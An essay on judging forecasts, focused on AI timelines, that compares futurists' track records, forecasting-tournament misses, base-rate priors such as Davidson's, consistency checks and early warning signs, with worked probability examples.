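Many forecasts are too vague to check. According to a 1964 forecast, automation would have advanced by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess computer, or anything else built by then, counts as a high-IQ machine. By contrast, a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in the world in 2000 can be checked against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but sources disagree about what counts as a city.

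Most forecasters also didn't state how confident they were, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who gets half their predictions right is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. It is also hard to tell whether a good record reflects skill or easy questions without scoring a simple alternative, such as extending the current trend. Muehlhauser adds that few of the forecasters had much reason to be careful, since nobody had firm plans to check their answers.

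Modern AI surveys avoid some of these problems by asking for probabilities and defining their terms. But forecasts of full automation of labour (FAOL) will still be hard to check, because they concern what machines *could* do. If nobody has built a robot undertaker, people can still disagree about whether anyone could. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also points out that the field has no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to calibrate against.

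### How well did past futurists do?

Holden Karnofsky and the software engineer Dan Luu have both looked at the records of well-known futurists, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a project that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb Research, whose staff searched about a third of the non-fiction by three science fiction writers and scored the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. When ambiguous cases are excluded, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road.

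Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score. Among the futurists he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu thinks they typically applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, it actually rose by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

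Percentages like these depend heavily on who does the scoring. An admirer of Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions (86%) as correct or nearly so. Luu got his 7% from a Wikipedia list that the admirer had cited. Karnofsky summarises two other projects, which found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, while those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

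The choice of predictions matters as much. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mainly because Caplan bets against other people's rash predictions. Someone who gets half of a set of surprising predictions right may know more about the future than someone who is always right about obvious ones. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear standard for "fine" and that others could disagree with him about the same predictions.

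About 45% of the technology forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* proved accurate. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90–95% confident. At 90% confidence, their average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the same predictions would have scored better with much less confidence.

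Karnofsky seems right that being overconfident is different from knowing nothing. He also thinks people should take current AI forecasts more seriously than the novelists' predictions, because far more work has gone into them. He may be right, but more work doesn't reliably produce better forecasts, as the next example shows.

### Errors about AI in both directions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they couldn't do most of it. Simon had also predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. (If his 1965 forecast were out by the same factor of four, it would come true in 2045, but one chess match is no basis for a correction.)

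More recently, careful forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

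| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

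These four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because they all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models. They are closer to one big mistake than four separate mistakes. But they show that people with excellent records elsewhere can badly underestimate AI.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply biased against new technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The machines actually removed 0.01 million.

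*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The typical individual did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

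The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel also seems to be lagging behind events. Before its spring 2026 survey closed, AI had nearly reached the time horizon that experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. The institute also reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' most common forecast of AI's importance in 2040 changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but forecasters who already expect to move their dates earlier again next year should move them now.

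The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has so far erred in the other direction. By the group's own grading early in 2026, measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three (24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months). That error is fairly small next to Simon's, but the grading covers only the scenario's first nine months.

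### Why one good year is weak evidence about thirty

A year without full automation is only weak evidence for a sceptic's long-range forecast, because almost anyone who didn't expect automation immediately was also right about that year. Suppose one forecaster gives full automation a 1% chance each year and another gives it 5%. If a year passes without it, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. After ten such years, the factor is still only about 1.5.

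Tetlock's study also has an example of this. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, on average, and other people gave 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. A forecaster's record on rare, dramatic events depends mostly on whether one has happened yet.

Forecasts of steady growth have a different problem, which is that small errors compound. If one person expects chips to improve by 40% a year and another expects 35%, their forecasts for next year differ by less than 4%, which would be hard to notice. After thirty years, the first expects chips to be about 24,000 times as good and the second about 8,000 times. They could also agree about the next few years but disagree about whether the trend will stop in 2035.

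Someone who predicted every benchmark score perfectly would still have to judge which score shows that a machine can run a grocery store. Checking the predictions against next year's scores won't test that judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100 and found almost no correlation. The most accurate quarter weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest, so their accuracy can't yet be used to settle the long-run disagreement. Short-run accuracy can still be useful. In Tetlock's study, the experts who had an advantage over five years still had one over 25, though on a subject where the causes stayed much the same.

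### Starting from a base rate

A forecast should usually start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. For a technology that nobody has ever built, there are no successes to count. Laplace's rule of succession, an old solution to this problem, starts with a 50% chance of success on the first attempt and lowers it after each failure. If each year of AI research counts as an attempt, the rule gives a 50% chance that researchers would build human-level AI in the field's first year, which is absurd.

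Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, proposed a better starting point in his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research became a field, as an attempt to build AGI, which he defined as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. He chose the chance of success in the first year by looking at cases such as other ambitious technologies that serious researchers had tried to build. His central estimate was 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

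If p is the chance of success in the first year and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

m ÷ (m + n + 1/p − 1)

If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then after 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the 24 years left until 2050 is 24 ÷ (24 + 70 + 299), or about 6%. It is 2% and 12% at the two ends of Davidson's range for the first-year chance, and 25% under Laplace's rule.

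Davidson also tried counting research effort and computation instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so the coming decades contain many more "attempts" than past ones. After weighing the different versions, he gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

These low estimates deliberately leave out how good AI has become. Updating from 6% to account for that requires estimating how much more likely today's systems would be if AGI were coming by 2050 than if it weren't. If they would be six times as likely, the odds rise from 6:94 to 36:94, a probability of about 28%. The factor of six is only an illustration, and people will disagree about it, but they can argue about it more usefully than about a date. Starting from the base rate also makes clear how strong the newer evidence must be to support a higher probability.

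### Checking that answers agree

Another useful test is to ask the same question in two ways. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys failed it when they put nearly identical milestones decades apart. A reader can test any forecaster, or herself, by asking for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, then asking a week later how likely the event is by that year.

A forecaster's answers for different periods should also fit together. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

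1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over twenty-five. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their answers too little as the period grew. The experts on nuclear weapons, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the formula. The formula shouldn't be applied rigidly to AI, because the chance of full automation probably isn't the same every year. But somebody who gives 10% by 2031 and only 12% by 2050 needs a reason to think that most of the chance of full automation by 2050 falls in the next five years.

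Two people can also give the same probability for different reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people who each give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of building them. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving but then only a 20% chance of building them. They would react very differently to news that the regime was secure. Similarly, two people could both give full automation by 2050 a 30% chance, one because robots may improve slowly and the other because voters may forbid it.

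### Allowing for a wrong model

A model's output is the chance of something *if the model is right*. Suppose a model gives full automation an 80% chance by 2050, and a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is basically sound. If it isn't sound, she falls back on a rougher estimate of 30%, which she might get from a base rate and a modest adjustment like the one above. Her overall estimate is:

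0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 56% + 9% = 65%

The estimate depends less on the fallback than on her trust in the model. Changing the fallback to 10% gives 59%, and changing it to 50% gives 71%. Cutting her trust from 70% to 40% lowers the estimate to 50%. Even if the model gave 100%, the estimate would rise only to 79%, because she still thinks the model has a 30% chance of being wrong.

No formula gives the 70%. The record of past futurists is a reason not to set it very high, and so is Cotra's revision of her own median by about twelve years within two years of publishing. How much to discount the model also depends on whether it already allows for unknown mistakes. If its builders widened their ranges for that reason, discounting it heavily again would count the same doubt twice.

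Several forecasting methods that agree may not deserve much more trust than one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing all show it. Their agreement is some evidence, but the methods aren't very independent, because survey respondents have read about the models, market bettors have read the surveys, and all of them have used ChatGPT.

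### Early signs

A forecast for 2050 is much more useful if the forecaster names evidence that could appear before then and change the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that people who expect slow progress should reconsider their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both signs concern computer work, so the table adds one for physical work and another for actual use.

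| Sign | Where things stood | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI finishes multi-week software projects alone | About half of 16-hour tasks, spring 2026 | Dates for computer work |
| AI substantially automates over half of AI research | Claude "leads" 26% at Anthropic, by the company's own count, August 2026 | The chance of a self-sustaining acceleration |
| Robots reliably do most household tasks in homes they haven't seen before | The best entry in a simulated contest scored 26%, late 2025 | Dates for every occupation |
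| People's share of tasks falls by 10% a year | About 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2023 | Dates for an economy that runs without human work |

It helps to decide beforehand how much a sign should change a forecast, because that makes it harder to find an excuse for keeping the same estimate later. Suppose the reader with the 65% estimate thinks AI has an 80% chance of finishing multi-week projects alone by the end of 2028 if full automation is coming by 2050, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If AI meets that deadline, her estimate should rise to 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.14), or 79%. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.21), or 38%.

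More of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. That question can be settled, although it is an odd one because it depends on one man's opinion.

### Is the computing limit more certain than the automation date?

Forecasts of what computers can't do and forecasts of when people will stop working rest on different things, and the first kind is probably easier to get right. *Futurism’s Track Record*, a LessWrong post based on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions, says futurists have been much better at judging what will be technically possible than at judging when it will arrive or how it will change society. The predictions that Karnofsky had scored show the same pattern:

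| | Right about what technology could do | Right about its economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% |

Asimov's 73% comes from only 15 predictions, and the technical ones may have been easier. But a forecast that also depends on wages, laws and customers is unlikely to be more reliable than a purely technical one.

The physics is the most certain part of the case against brute-force simulation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy ordinary computers would need to rerun evolution, regardless of chip prices or politics. The amount of computation needed is much less certain, since a cleverer search might reduce it by ten orders of magnitude or more. Prices are also uncertain, even for well-understood equipment. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50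 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Predicting a date for full automation involves some of these uncertainties and adds others. Suppose the 65% in the worked example is the chance that machines *could* do every occupation by 2050. If they could, there is perhaps a 20% chance that businesses, voters and customers will have let them do all of that work by then. The chance that the economy will run without human work by 2050 is then only 13%. The 20% is a guess that physics can't help narrow down.

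So it makes sense to be more confident that nobody will simulate every neuron in evolutionary history by 2050 than about any date for full automation. Even that confidence should be based on the energy required, not just today's prices. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, respectable opinion in the past almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically feasible.
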